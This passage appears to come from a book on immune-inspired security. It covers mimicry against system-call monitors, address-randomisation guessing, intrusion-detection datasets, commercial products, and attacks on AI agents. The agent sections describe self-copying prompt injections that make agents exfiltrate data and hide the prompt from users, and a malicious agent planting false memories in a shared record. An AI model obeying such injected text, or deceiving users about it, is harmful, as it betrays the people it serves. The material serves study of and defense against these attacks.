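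The argument from different profiles is weaker than it looks, because an attacker does not need the target's whole profile. Wagner and Soto had suggested that an attacker could collect profiles from several machines of the same type and use only the sequences common to all of them. Those sequences would have to be enough to carry out the whole attack, and neither group tested whether profiles from different sites overlap that much.

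Several years into research on automated disguise, Forrest and colleagues conceded that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can probably evade almost any monitor based on system calls, if that monitor is the only defense. Sana Security, which sold a product based on their method, added a layer in front of the monitor to block injected code. The product also checked the details of calls involving files, which makes it harder to pass off a harmful call as normal.

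### What resistance to disguise costs

Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argued in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that researchers were giving up too much to resist mimicry. Some new detectors recorded more about each call, such as its details or the chain of functions that led to it. One that examined the details caught Wagner and Soto's disguised attack, because padding calls often have unusual details. But a detector that records more has more to learn, so it needs longer training and tends to raise more false alarms.

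The alternative, a model derived from the program's code, avoids false alarms but accepts every behavior that a monitor could have learned by watching the program. If both check the same information about each call, the model therefore accepts at least as many disguised attacks as the monitor. These models resisted mimicry better in practice only because they checked more information. They also accept any harmful code already in the program, such as code that accepts a secret password, which Somayaji and Forrest's monitor detected because nobody had used the password during training.

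Inoue and Somayaji also reexamined the attacks in the 1996 experiment. Only one, the overlong error message that overwrote part of sendmail, could reasonably have been disguised with Wagner and Soto's method. Most of the others misused existing features, so the attacker had no injected code in which to hide anything. They pointed out that attackers can also get around firewalls and virus scanners, but organizations still use them because they stop many attacks with little trouble. They thought anomaly detection had not been widely adopted because of problems with training and false alarms, rather than because of mimicry.

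Inoue and Somayaji are probably right about why few organizations adopted system-call monitors. Their count of attacks is less reassuring, because the attackers had no reason to choose attacks they could disguise. If the monitors had become common, attackers would presumably have favoured flaws that let them hide what they were doing. Inoue and Somayaji proposed combining the results of several simple detectors that watch different things, each tuned for few false alarms, so that an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. That seems a sensible compromise, though they had not tested it against someone trying to evade the detectors.

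### Making every computer different

Microbes also adapt to the body's defenses, much faster than the body can change. Somayaji notes that bacteria reproduce every 20 minutes and people every 20 years, which gives bacteria about half a million generations for each human one. Variation in MHC among people limits what a microbe gains by adapting, since a virus such as Epstein–Barr has evolved to avoid only certain MHC types.

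Computers have very little of this variation. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley observed in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997) that manufacturers try to make every copy of a program identical, so an attack that works on one machine is likely to work on thousands. If an attacker had to adapt each attack to a particular machine, only the most valuable targets would be worth the effort, and their owners could afford stronger protection. Investigators of the 1988 Internet worm had already noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine.

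Writing several versions of every program by hand would be far too expensive, so in 1997 Forrest and colleagues proposed having the computer randomly vary details that do not matter to the user. A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory each variable goes. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, usually settle these details the same way every time. The proposed variations included inserting instructions that do nothing, changing the order of instructions, rearranging memory, and giving system files different names on each machine.

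Many attacks work by sending a program more input than it has set aside space for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address where the program is to continue, so the program runs code the attacker chose. The attacker needs to know exactly how far that address is from the start of the input. Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of eight, to every such space larger than 16 bytes. The change stopped a known attack on lpr. It had almost no effect on the speed of the two programs they measured, and they estimated that programs would need 10% to 15% more of this kind of memory.

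There were only eight possible amounts of padding, so an attacker who knew about the scheme might succeed about one time in eight if only one space mattered. The padding also left a second copy of the attacker's code at a predictable address. Forrest and colleagues noticed this and suggested randomising that address as well.

Diversity of this kind does not protect against mistakes in a program's logic, which are the same in every version. It can also cause problems for legitimate software, since a program may depend on an accidental detail of memory without its programmers knowing, and testing is harder when every copy is different. Somayaji later pointed out that the method is not very biological. Variation in living things comes from sexual reproduction, death and the splitting of species, none of which has an obvious equivalent in ordinary software.

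### Guessing a random address

The most successful form of the idea is address-space randomisation, which other programmers developed for Linux and OpenBSD. Each time a program starts, the operating system puts its main parts at randomly chosen places in memory. An attacker who wants to make the program run a particular piece of code then has to guess where it is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Somayaji reported in 2007 that Windows Vista and many versions of Linux included it, and it is now standard.

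The protection from a randomized layout depends on the number of possible positions, which is 2^n if the position has n random bits. If the layout stays the same between guesses, the attacker can cross off each wrong position and needs (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about 2^(n−1). If the program gets a new random layout after every guess, the attacker can't rule out any position and needs 2^n guesses on average. Re-randomizing after every guess therefore only doubles the work, which is the same as adding one random bit.

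Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested the defense on a 32-bit Linux machine. Only 16 of the 32 bits in a memory address were random, so the shared library that the attack needed had 65,536 possible positions. The system could not randomize the last 12 bits, because they give a position within a block of memory that it moves as a unit, and it left the first four alone to avoid breaking up the available space.

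The target was the Apache web server, with an added flaw like one in a real Oracle product. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes. The server replaced it with another that had the same layout, so 32,768 guesses would be enough on average. In ten trials the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, averaging 216. The conditions favored the attacker, since the two machines shared a fast local network and the server allowed 150 connections at once. An attack over the internet would probably have taken longer.

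The average time works out at about 150 guesses a second. The table applies that pace to larger numbers of random bits.

| Random bits | Average guesses, same layout | Average guesses, new layout each time | Average time, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 65,536 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | 524,288 | About 1 million | About 1 hour |
| 28 | 134 million | 268 million | 10 days |
| 40 | 550 billion | 1.1 trillion | 115 years |

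A 32-bit machine could randomize at most 20 bits of a memory address without major changes to how it managed memory. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available, and thought nobody could make enough guesses to defeat that much randomization without being noticed.

Shacham and colleagues doubted that noticing the thousands of crashes an attack on 16 bits causes within a few minutes would help much. An administrator could not diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a program that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take a website offline by crashing it. (Amazon reportedly lost about $180,000 for each hour offline in 2000.) If the defense reacted only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute and still succeed in about two and a half days. An attacker with many machines could also send each guess from a different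 one to get around a defense that blocked suspicious network addresses.

They concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit was slowing worms slightly. Some worms would slow down much more. Slammer sent a single packet to each address and moved on. If only one packet in 65,536 had contained the right guess, its doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to more than six days, although the wrong guesses would have crashed many servers. A worm that spent 216 seconds on each victim would need about an hour to infect 75,000 machines, even if it never wasted time on the wrong target. That is still very fast, but a defense like Vigilante, which needs only seconds, could protect most of them.

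Most computers now have 64-bit processors, so the hardware no longer imposes the shortage of random bits that made the 2004 attack practical. But a system may not use all the bits available. Windows Vista gave a program's main code only eight random bits, or 256 possible positions. Attackers have also found ways to avoid guessing the whole address at once. Some flaws let them discover it one byte at a time, so 40 random bits take at most 5 × 256 = 1,280 guesses instead of about a trillion. Other flaws make the program reveal an address. Changing the layout often adds little protection against guessing, but it helps against leaks because a leaked address soon stops being correct.

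### Retesting the defenses of language models

Developers of language models face adaptive attackers who need only text. These attackers use prompt injection, and they also use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested published defenses against both, using stronger attacks that adapted to the defense, and the attacks got past them. The title refers to the attacker's advantage, which is that the defender has to commit to a design first and the attacker can then look for what it fails to cover.

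Testing a defense on a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for an attacker who can keep trying new ones. Suppose a filter stops 99 of 100 prompts on a list, for an attack success rate of 1%. If each new prompt also had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A real attacker would probably do better, because each failure gives some information about what to change.

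In 2002, Wagner and Soto asked that every published proposal for an intrusion detector include a detailed analysis of how an attacker could evade it. Inoue and Somayaji's objection is a good reason to also measure false alarms and detection of ordinary attacks, since a defense can get better at detecting disguised attacks by getting worse at something else.

Testers should try to defeat a new defense with its complete design, its code, a similar system to practise on, and enough time for many attempts. The defense passes if it still stops most of their attacks without raising more false alarms than its users can handle. The only details that may be withheld from the testers are secrets that each machine can generate for itself, such as a random memory layout, and that have too many possible values to guess. If the defense keeps learning after installation, the testers should also get several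 weeks to retrain it.

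## Judging test results and products

Few immune-inspired defenses have faced an adaptive attacker. Most published results come from running a detector on recorded traffic, and for years many researchers used the same few recordings.

### The DARPA and KDD Cup data

To measure a detector's mistakes, researchers need traffic with every attack labelled. Real traffic is private, and nobody knows the intention behind every connection. So in 1998 DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to simulate an Air Force base's network. One computer posed as many machines to generate all the ordinary traffic, while scripts launched attacks, mostly against a handful of real machines. Research groups tuned their detectors on seven weeks of labelled recordings, then ran them on new recordings.

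The laboratory repeated the exercise in 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that eight groups took part and that the data contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types. This time two of the three training weeks contained no attacks, so an anomaly detector could learn from clean data.

KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, used a table made from the 1998 recordings for its 1999 competition. Each row contains 41 measurements of one connection, such as its duration and the number of bytes sent, and a label showing whether the connection belonged to an attack. The table is free and easy to use, so it became a standard test for new algorithms. Stibor used it to compare spherical detectors with a support vector machine.

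McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) criticized the DARPA data in detail. McHugh mainly objected that nobody had shown the artificial traffic would set off as many false alarms as real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory had matched some features of real traffic, such as the words in emails and how often people used Unix programs. But real networks also carry a lot of harmless junk, including malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, which a detector might reasonably flag. McHugh found no sign that the simulation included such traffic.

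The simulated base also had very little network traffic. On four days that McHugh checked, traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits a second, while a university engineering school with about 1,000 computers averaged about 10,000 kilobits a second. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raised ten false alarms on the busiest of those four days would raise nearly 2,000 a day at the school.

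The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. Only 64 of the 311 attacks in the 1998 data were probes, although probes were by far the most common attack in practice. A detector that caught every probe and nothing else would score 21% on this mix, but 90% on a network where nine attacks in ten were probes. In the test recordings, 45 attacks were aimed at one machine and another 40 at two others. A research group could therefore have cut its false alarms by ignoring the rest of the base, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

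### Clues that exist only in the simulation

*KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) describes a worse fault, which Mahoney and Chan found in 2003. Every packet carries a number called its time to live, which each router reduces by one so that lost packets eventually disappear. In the DARPA data, this number was 126 or 253 for all the malicious packets, and 127 or 254 for almost all the harmless ones, presumably because the attacks had passed through one more router. A detector could get a nearly perfect score by checking this number, without learning anything about attacks.

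Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, compared the simulated traffic in this dataset with traffic from a real university server. The simulated traffic had far fewer distinct values for features such as remote addresses. An anomaly detector could therefore treat any new address as suspicious and raise few false alarms, but a real server gets connections from new addresses all the time. When they added real traffic to the simulated data, the five anomaly detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, though the reasons for the remaining detections were more plausible.

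The KDD Cup table leaves out the time to live, so a detector can't use that clue, but the table is built from the same artificial traffic. More than three quarters of the rows in the full training set are duplicates, so a detector can get most of its score by repeatedly recognising the same few floods of traffic. About 80% of the original rows belong to attacks, so a program that flagged everything would be right about 80% of the time.

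That proportion also hides the base-rate problem that Axelsson described. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of normal connections. With the KDD Cup mix, 99.7% of its alarms are real, but on a network where one connection in 100,000 is an attack, only 0.1% of them are.

Brugger thought the DARPA data could still show whether a detector catches known attacks, but considered any false-alarm results meaningless. That conclusion came from testing Snort, which matches signatures. For an anomaly detector, even the detection rate is doubtful, because the detector may be responding to quirks of the simulation. A bad score on these data is still a warning, since the task is probably easier than detecting attacks on a real network.

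By 2007, according to Brugger, many network security reviewers would reject a paper that relied only on these data, but data-mining researchers still used them widely. Newer data are not necessarily better. McHugh quotes a researcher who had compared methods for finding particular words in recorded speech. The researcher's results changed whenever the set of recordings changed, and became stable only after the set grew much larger.

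### Why anomaly detectors succeed in papers

Better data would not remove every obstacle. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning worked well in other fields but network operators rarely used it to find new attacks.

They argued that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at recognising things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary email. An anomaly detector usually has only normal traffic to learn from and must treat everything else as suspicious, which works only if its model of normal traffic is nearly complete. This is hard to achieve because traffic varies so much, even within one network and from hour to hour. Averages over longer periods are steadier but may hide a small attack.

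Mistakes also do more harm in security, where a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may cause serious damage. By contrast, an online shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, and software that reads printed text can correct some of its errors with a spelling checker.

Even a correct detection can be hard to use. If a computer sends an unusual amount of data to a new address, the detector can flag the transfer, but the operator needs to know whether the data is being stolen or backed up to a new service. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Somayaji had made much the same point in 2007, citing the work of finding out what an anomaly means as one fundamental reason program monitors were not widely adopted.

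Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to use machine learning more carefully here, not to abandon it. They recommended picking a narrow kind of attack, explaining why the measurements should reveal it, and examining individual false alarms and misses instead of only counting them. They would be most convinced by a network operator who used the system and found it helpful in daily work.

Their argument is strongest against detectors that watch a whole network for anything unusual, and weaker where normal behaviour varies little. Somayaji and Forrest's monitor, for example, worked far better on a mail program than on a web browser. I expect a detector for one stable program to transfer from the laboratory to real use much better than a detector for a whole office.

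### What the field concluded about itself

Garrett's 2005 paper *How Do We Evaluate Artificial Immune Systems?* proposed two tests for each family of immune-inspired methods. A method is distinctive if nobody can rewrite its data structures and operations as those of an existing method. It is effective if it produces unique, better or faster results on a task of practical interest.

| Family | Distinctive? | Effective? |
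|---|---|---|
| Negative selection | Yes | Yes |
| Clonal selection: copy the best candidates and mutate them, as B cells do | Yes | Sometimes, but immune networks may replace it |
| Immune networks: detectors that also stimulate or suppress one another | Yes | Yes, but needs newer and broader comparisons |
| Danger theory | Not judged, because it was too new | Not judged |

Only negative selection and immune networks clearly passed both tests. Garrett judged the field as a whole "almost" useful. The biggest difficulty was that immune-inspired methods were indisputably the best choice for few tasks.

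A method needs only one "yes" out of three to pass the second test and count as "effective". Negative selection got its "yes" for uniqueness, partly because separate machines can share the detectors, and partly because of negative databases, which store everything except the protected data so that the data are hard to recover. On the quality of its results, Garrett answered "in some cases, perhaps", and no study had shown that it was faster than other methods. Only Dasgupta seemed to have compared it with another method, neural networks. A buyer therefore can't infer from Garrett's "effective" that negative selection detects intrusions well.

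The evidence for immune networks was even further from security. Garrett was impressed by one that removed false reflections from satellite-positioning data. (The text counts this as a unique result and calls immune networks slow, while the summary table has these two answers the other way round. The verdict is the same either way, because Garrett also gave them a "yes" for quality.)

Kim, Bentley and others later extended Aickelin and colleagues' review of intrusion detection. Among dozens of proposals, they found only six complete systems that worked in real time. Four came from the University of New Mexico, and two of those were versions of LISYS. The others were IBM's virus system and Cfengine, a program that keeps many computers in the state an administrator specifies. None of the six had more than one layer of detection.

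In their review, Aickelin and colleagues concluded that relatively simple systems could work on relatively simple problems. They found that negative selection, the most popular method for intrusion detection, had not had great success in real use, and they blamed gaps in coverage and the computing time it needed, which Kim and Bentley had once estimated in centuries. One virus detector from a US Air Force group caught up to 89% of test infections but would have taken about a year to scan an eight-gigabyte disk. The reviewers thought the assumption that unfamiliar means hostile might be a deeper problem, because faster algorithms would not fix it. Several of them had built immune-inspired systems themselves and had little reason to be harsh, which makes these conclusions more credible.

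Somayaji, who had worked on the New Mexico systems, wrote in 2007 that biological terms in a new security paper were generally a sign of poor research. Somayaji argued that few people know both fields well, so most such papers either take little from biology or are weak as security research. Somayaji still thought the failures showed that the field was immature, not that biology was the wrong model. That view is harder to believe now that the negative selection algorithm is more than 30 years old.

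### Sana Security

Hofmeyr finished the doctoral thesis on LISYS in 1999 and founded Sana Security soon afterwards. The company's first product, Primary Response, was built around system-call monitoring, the New Mexico group's other method, rather than LISYS or negative selection. It protected programs on servers, where behaviour is fairly regular.

Sana's later product for personal computers instead looked for combinations of behaviour typical of malicious software, such as hiding itself, starting whenever the computer does and recording what the user types. This is closer to Kephart's approach at IBM, and it suits personal computers, where people install new programs far more often than on servers.

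In January 2009 the antivirus company AVG bought Sana and then sold its technology as AVG Identity Protection. Immune-inspired research therefore led to a product, but most of what reached home users was the general idea of judging programs by their behaviour. The purchase shows that AVG thought the technology was worth buying, but not how many attacks the product caught or how often it was wrong.

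### Darktrace

Darktrace used the comparison with the immune system much more in its marketing. Mathematicians and former British intelligence staff founded the company in Cambridge, England, in 2013, and it called its main product the Enterprise Immune System. The product analyzes a copy of the network's traffic, learns how each user and device usually behaves, and scores departures from that pattern. It compares each device with its own past behavior and with similar devices.

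The company says the product combines several kinds of machine learning with Bayesian statistics, a method of updating the probability of an explanation as evidence arrives. As a simplified example, suppose one laptop in 1,000 is under an intruder's control. One laptop makes a large upload, which is 20 times as likely on a laptop with an intruder as on one without, and contacts a rare address, which is five times as likely. Neither clue alone would justify much attention. If the two are independent, though, together they multiply the odds of an intruder by 100, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 9%. If one new backup service causes both, they are not independent, and the calculation exaggerates the danger.

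Very little of Darktrace's product is immunological. It learns what is normal for one organization, which resembles the immune system learning to recognize self, and a companion product called Antigena could block a device's unusual connections while allowing its usual ones. Darktrace's public descriptions do not include random detectors, negative selection or an equivalent of T cells. In NIST's terms, the product is an anomaly detector with an automated response. In 2022 the company dropped the immune names and called the two products DETECT and RESPOND.

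Most of the public evidence about how well these products work comes from Darktrace and its customers. Accounts of attacks that Darktrace's product caught are evidence that it can catch some, but they don't show how many it missed. An ordinary free trial has the same weakness, because nobody knows what attacks were there to find. Customers also rarely publish the number of false alarms.

Commercial success is not a substitute for this evidence. Darktrace joined the London stock market in 2021, and the US private-equity firm Thoma Bravo bought it in October 2024 for about $5.3 billion. Investors may have valued its customers and sales staff as much as its detection. In 2023 a short seller, an investor who profits if a share price falls, questioned its accounts, and the accountancy firm EY reviewed its financial processes, but neither measured detection. Darktrace's sales do weaken one reading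 of Sommer and Paxson, though, since thousands of organizations have paid for a product that looks for unusual behaviour across a whole network.

### Ideas that spread without the algorithms

Large organizations now commonly run endpoint detection and response software, sold by CrowdStrike and other companies. It records which programs start on each computer, what files they change and where they connect. It follows two of the 1997 principles because it judges programs by what they do and can respond on the affected machine. But these products generally also rely on rules and models drawn from known attacks and on a central service run by the vendor, so they are not a population of independent detectors.

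It is hard to say how much of this came from immunology. Security engineers could have developed behavioural monitoring without it, and many probably did. The link is clearer for Sana and Cfengine, whose creator, Mark Burgess, wrote about it in immunological terms. Aickelin and colleagues cite Burgess's estimate that Cfengine had run on about 10,000 machines. Cfengine repairs departures from a policy that an administrator writes, so it does not have to discover what is normal.

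Randomised memory is the most widely used idea connected to this research. Neither it nor HP's virus throttle has to learn what is normal. Negative selection, LISYS's life cycle of detectors and the dendritic cell algorithm have mostly stayed in research papers. The ideas that spread were simple to explain and worked without a long training period or frequent alarms that somebody had to check.

### A checklist for buyers and reviewers

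- **Where did the traffic come from?** Results on the DARPA or KDD Cup data alone are not evidence about a live network. For other simulated data, ask for a comparison with real traffic.
- **How many false alarms would there be each day?** Multiply the false-alarm rate by the number of decisions the product will make on your network, then by the minutes needed to check each alarm.
- **How much normal activity was in the test?** A detector with no false alarms in 100 normal sessions could still have a true rate of about 3%.
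- **What is the simplest method that does as well?** Compare the product with a list of previously seen behaviour, a standard statistical method and the tools you already have.
- **Why did it raise each alarm?** Read a sample of correct detections as well as mistakes. If the reason is an accident of the test, such as a packet's time to live, the detection doesn't count.
- **What did it miss?** During a trial, have your own testers carry out attacks without telling the vendor when or how, and let them adapt to the product.
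- **What happens after a mistake?** Test the automatic response on a harmless program, and time how long it takes to restore normal service.
- **Would the description still make sense without the biology?** Ask the vendor to explain what the product measures, how it decides and what it does next without using the word "immune".

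## Protecting AI agents from self-copying instructions

An attacker can infect a group of AI agents with text that gets each agent to repeat it, without finding a flaw in any program. The agents already read messages from strangers and send messages to one another, so if one agent repeats the text, it will reach the next through ordinary email or the messages agents exchange as they work together.

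### How a prompt spreads

Morris II was one of the first demonstrations of self-copying instructions. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, attacked email assistants in two ways. In the first, the assistant stores incoming emails in a database and searches it when writing replies. The malicious email stays there until a later message causes the assistant to retrieve it and copy it into the reply. In the second, the researchers hid the malicious prompt in an image, and the model's output made the assistant forward the message immediately. Neither attack requires the user to click on anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, though, that the stolen information went to other users in the chain and not back to the attacker.

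*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrates a prompt that copies itself between agents working as a team. The prompt instructs each agent to drop its own task, carry out a step that suits its tools, and pass the whole prompt on. To steal data, one agent reads an infected document, another adds records from a database, and a third writes code that sends them to the attacker. In attacks meant to deceive the user, the last agent leaves the prompt out of its answer, so the user sees no sign of it.

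Self-copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. Attacks that did not copy themselves struggled to get past two agents in that setting. Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the prompt reached every agent in about five turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50.

The self-copying prompt's spread through the town depended on how the agents' memory worked. A language model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10, and the prompt included a request for a 10. GPT-4o gave the prompt a 10, but an average of only 1.94 when the researchers removed the request. The agents then stopped retrieving the prompt, so the infection died out after three turns.

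*AgentWorm* (2026) moved from small simulations to a production-scale agent system. Its attack worked 63% of the time across five language models and kept spreading from agent to agent.

### Recognising and marking copied text

A self-copying prompt has to appear in both an agent's input and its output. Cohen and colleagues, who created the Morris II worm, therefore built Virtual Donkey, a filter that looks for outputs suspiciously similar to inputs. They report that it caught every worm message in their test and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It also worked on jailbreaks and emails unlike those they had used to develop it.

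If one message in 1,000 carried a worm, though, the filter would raise about 15 false alarms for each worm it caught. An attacker might also evade the filter by getting agents to paraphrase a prompt when they pass it on.

Lee and Tiwari tried a defense they call LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of every message so that the receiving agent knows it did not come from the user. On its own, tagging cut attack success by only 5%, presumably because an agent can know where a message came from and still obey it.

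Lee and Tiwari had more success with marking, which adds a symbol to text from other agents. Marking stopped every attack until they put underscores between the words of their prompt, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. Marking and tagging together stopped all the attacks. However, they wrote those attacks by hand, and they warn that prompts generated by an algorithm can get past such defenses.

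### False memories as a vaccine

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to vaccinate AI agents by giving each one a false memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it, which they called a passive vaccine. In an active vaccine, the false memory also includes warning the other agents.

The researchers tested the vaccines in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Once the agents had started an ordinary research task, they sent one agent a message designed to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. They used 12 such messages and five OpenAI models, and ran 180 simulations with each defense. The false memories did not mention explosions; one was about a request to send the laboratory's microscope to an address.

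For comparison, the researchers gave other agents written safety instructions, either to beware of suspicious messages or to actively stop them from spreading. In a separate experiment, they measured cooperation as the share of unusual but harmless requests that an agent accepted.

| Defense | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
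| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine prevented about as many explosions as the instructions did, so its main advantage is keeping agents cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of harmless requests both with no defense and with the active vaccine, but only 17% with active instructions. The passive vaccine's gain of less than seven points could be due to chance.

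The results also varied between models. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half the simulations with or without the passive vaccine, but in 14% with the active vaccine. All five models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a vaccine would work on current models.

The active vaccine helps because agents that become suspicious warn the rest. In one simulation, the first agent obeyed the malicious message, but the agents it contacted refused and alerted other agents. A mistaken warning could spread the same way, which was also the weakness of Kephart's kill signal. The cooperation experiment would not have revealed this problem, because it tested how single agents responded to a request, not how a false warning affects a team.

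Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple attacks. They also noticed that agents mostly passed on new versions of the malicious message instead of exact copies. This would make it harder to stop the spread with a filter that compares wording.

The vaccine works because agents trust their own memories, and attackers can exploit the same trust. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack on three agents that solve problems by debate and save a record of each success. One malicious agent plants a false correction in such a record. When a similar problem comes up, the system retrieves the record and the malicious agent says that the correction applies. The others may give the correction extra weight because it comes from a task they solved together. Vaccines should therefore be stored where agents can read them but not change them.

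### A cure that spreads

*Cowpox* (2025) describes a defense for agents that keep an album of images and retrieve some of them during conversations, which gives a malicious image a way to spread. When one of a few protected agents identifies an infected image, it makes a harmless version that other agents are likely to retrieve. This version then spreads from agent to agent the same way the malicious image does, and agents that have it in their albums do not become infected.

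With about 3% of agents protected, more than 95% of infected agents recovered, but about 90% of all agents had been infected at some point. That might be acceptable if the infection only makes agents give wrong answers for a while, but recovery comes too late if it makes them send out private files. Agents that receive a spreading cure also need a way to check that it is genuine, and a replay test like Vigilante's would prove less with a language model.

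### How AgentAntibody works

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTANTIBODY*, built a defense that keeps learning, unlike the fixed example that Peigné and colleagues used as a vaccine. It is meant to stop harmful actions that fit the user's instructions. Suppose a user tells an agent to handle requests for a financial report, and someone outside the company emails to ask for it. Sending the report is a reasonable way to carry out the instruction, but the user may not want it to leave the company without approval.

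AgentAntibody first uses a language model to find every passage in the email that could influence the agent, whether or not it looks malicious. The model describes each passage by its request, the tactic used to get that request granted, and how the passage relates to the user's task. In this email, an outsider asks for internal financial material, presents the request as routine, and exploits the fact that the user never said who may receive the report. The description leaves out names and addresses, so it would also fit another outsider asking for another document. Weng and colleagues call this description an epitope, after the part of a microbe that an antibody binds to.

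The next step compares this description with a library of stored antibodies. Each antibody contains a description of its own, conditions that should hold, exclusions that rule out a match, and a threshold. A language model scores how well the antibody covers each of the three parts of the new description, from 0 to 1. The confidence in a match is

C = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3 × G,

where G is the share of the conditions that hold, or 0 if any exclusion applies.

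In Weng and colleagues' example, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.92. The report is not public and the user has not authorised sending it outside, so both conditions hold and G is 1. C is therefore 0.92, which is above this antibody's threshold of 0.75, so the antibody matches. If only one condition held, C would be 0.46 and the antibody would not match. If the user had explicitly approved the transfer, an exclusion would apply and C would be 0.

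Each antibody has its own response. This one blocks the agent from sending this report to this address until the user agrees. The agent can still find the report, and it asks the user whether to share it. Other antibodies might remove a malicious passage or change the agent's plan.

AgentAntibody then updates its antibodies based on the outcome. If the user reports a harmful action that no antibody matched, it makes a new antibody from the description of the passage responsible. If an antibody matched but failed to stop the action, AgentAntibody usually strengthens that antibody's response. If the user says that a block was a mistake, it adds an exclusion or makes the antibody harder to trigger. A block that the user does not comment on counts as weak evidence and cannot change the antibody's response or its threshold for triggering, so the defense does not become stricter just because it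 has blocked something before.

Before saving a change, AgentAntibody removes names, addresses and other details, then checks the revised antibody against the event that led to the change. For example, a new antibody must recognise the attack that got through. This check resembles the body's memory of past infections more than its screening of T cells, because AgentAntibody does not test each new antibody against a collection of the user's harmless tasks.

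### What the antibodies learned

Weng and colleagues tested AgentAntibody on two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and on one they wrote, LatentBoundaryBench. Each of nine agents faced 80 attacks. The library started empty, and the researchers scored every attack before letting the library learn from it. Averaged over the three benchmarks, 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, compared with 6.1% of all 80. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate over the last 50 attacks was 1.5% on AgentDojo, 4% on AgentDyn and zero on LatentBoundaryBench.

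By the end, the libraries held only 2.44 antibodies on average. This is good evidence that one antibody can recognise many versions of an attack, but the benchmark made that easier. Each agent in LatentBoundaryBench faced only two kinds of violation, with 40 examples of each, so two good antibodies could in principle have covered all 80.

The system needs to store attacks in abstract form, because exact text has the same weakness as the freepics.exe signature. When Weng and colleagues stored the exact text of each attack instead, the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 100% on LatentBoundaryBench and from 11.7% to 27.5% on AgentDyn.

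AgentAntibody's limited responses were just as important for keeping agents useful. In a version that stopped the whole task whenever an antibody matched, attack success stayed the same or fell slightly, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed under attack dropped from 99% to 21% on LatentBoundaryBench and from 57.5% to 13.8% on AgentDojo.

A defense that starts with an empty library can't add antibodies until some attacks get through, so the researchers also tried starting with prewritten ones. Three volunteers who had not seen the attacks each wrote three per agent, using general knowledge of security. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often require an agent to follow helpful instructions from other people, these antibodies blocked more attacks but also interfered with harmless work.

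| Model | Attack success, empty library | Attack success, pre-loaded | Harmless tasks completed, empty library | Harmless tasks completed, pre-loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.7% | 3.6% | 53.3% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.5% | 0.8% | 60.0% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 18.8% | 10.4% | 62.2% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.2% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 64.4% |

The pre-loaded antibodies caused an autoimmune reaction. On average, they reduced attack success by about five percentage points, but they also reduced harmless-task success by 11. If one task in 100 contained an attack, they would make roughly 200 harmless tasks fail for every successful attack they prevented. That could be worthwhile for an agent that makes large payments, but probably not for one that sorts email. The harmless-task rates come from only 45 tasks per model, but they fell for all four models. The pre-loaded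 antibodies caused no consistent loss on the other two benchmarks.

Screening might reduce the damage. Before adding an antibody, a user could run it against a few hundred past tasks that went well and discard or narrow it if it matched too many. This would be negative selection, but with candidates from a much better source than random strings.

### An attacker who knows the library

The tests used fixed examples of attacks, so no attacker used knowledge of AgentAntibody's library or changed an attack after seeing it fail. Given what happened to other defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacks' low success rates are not reliable estimates of how AgentAntibody would do against an adaptive attacker.

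Such an attacker could try to write a request that appears to meet an exclusion, or could target the language models that do the matching. These models have to read the attacker's text, so they might follow instructions in it too. The tests used GPT-4o mini for all of them, and when GPT-4o mini worked as an agent without any defense, 46.6% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. The matching models may be harder to mislead because they only have to describe the text, not act on it, but the tests did not measure this.

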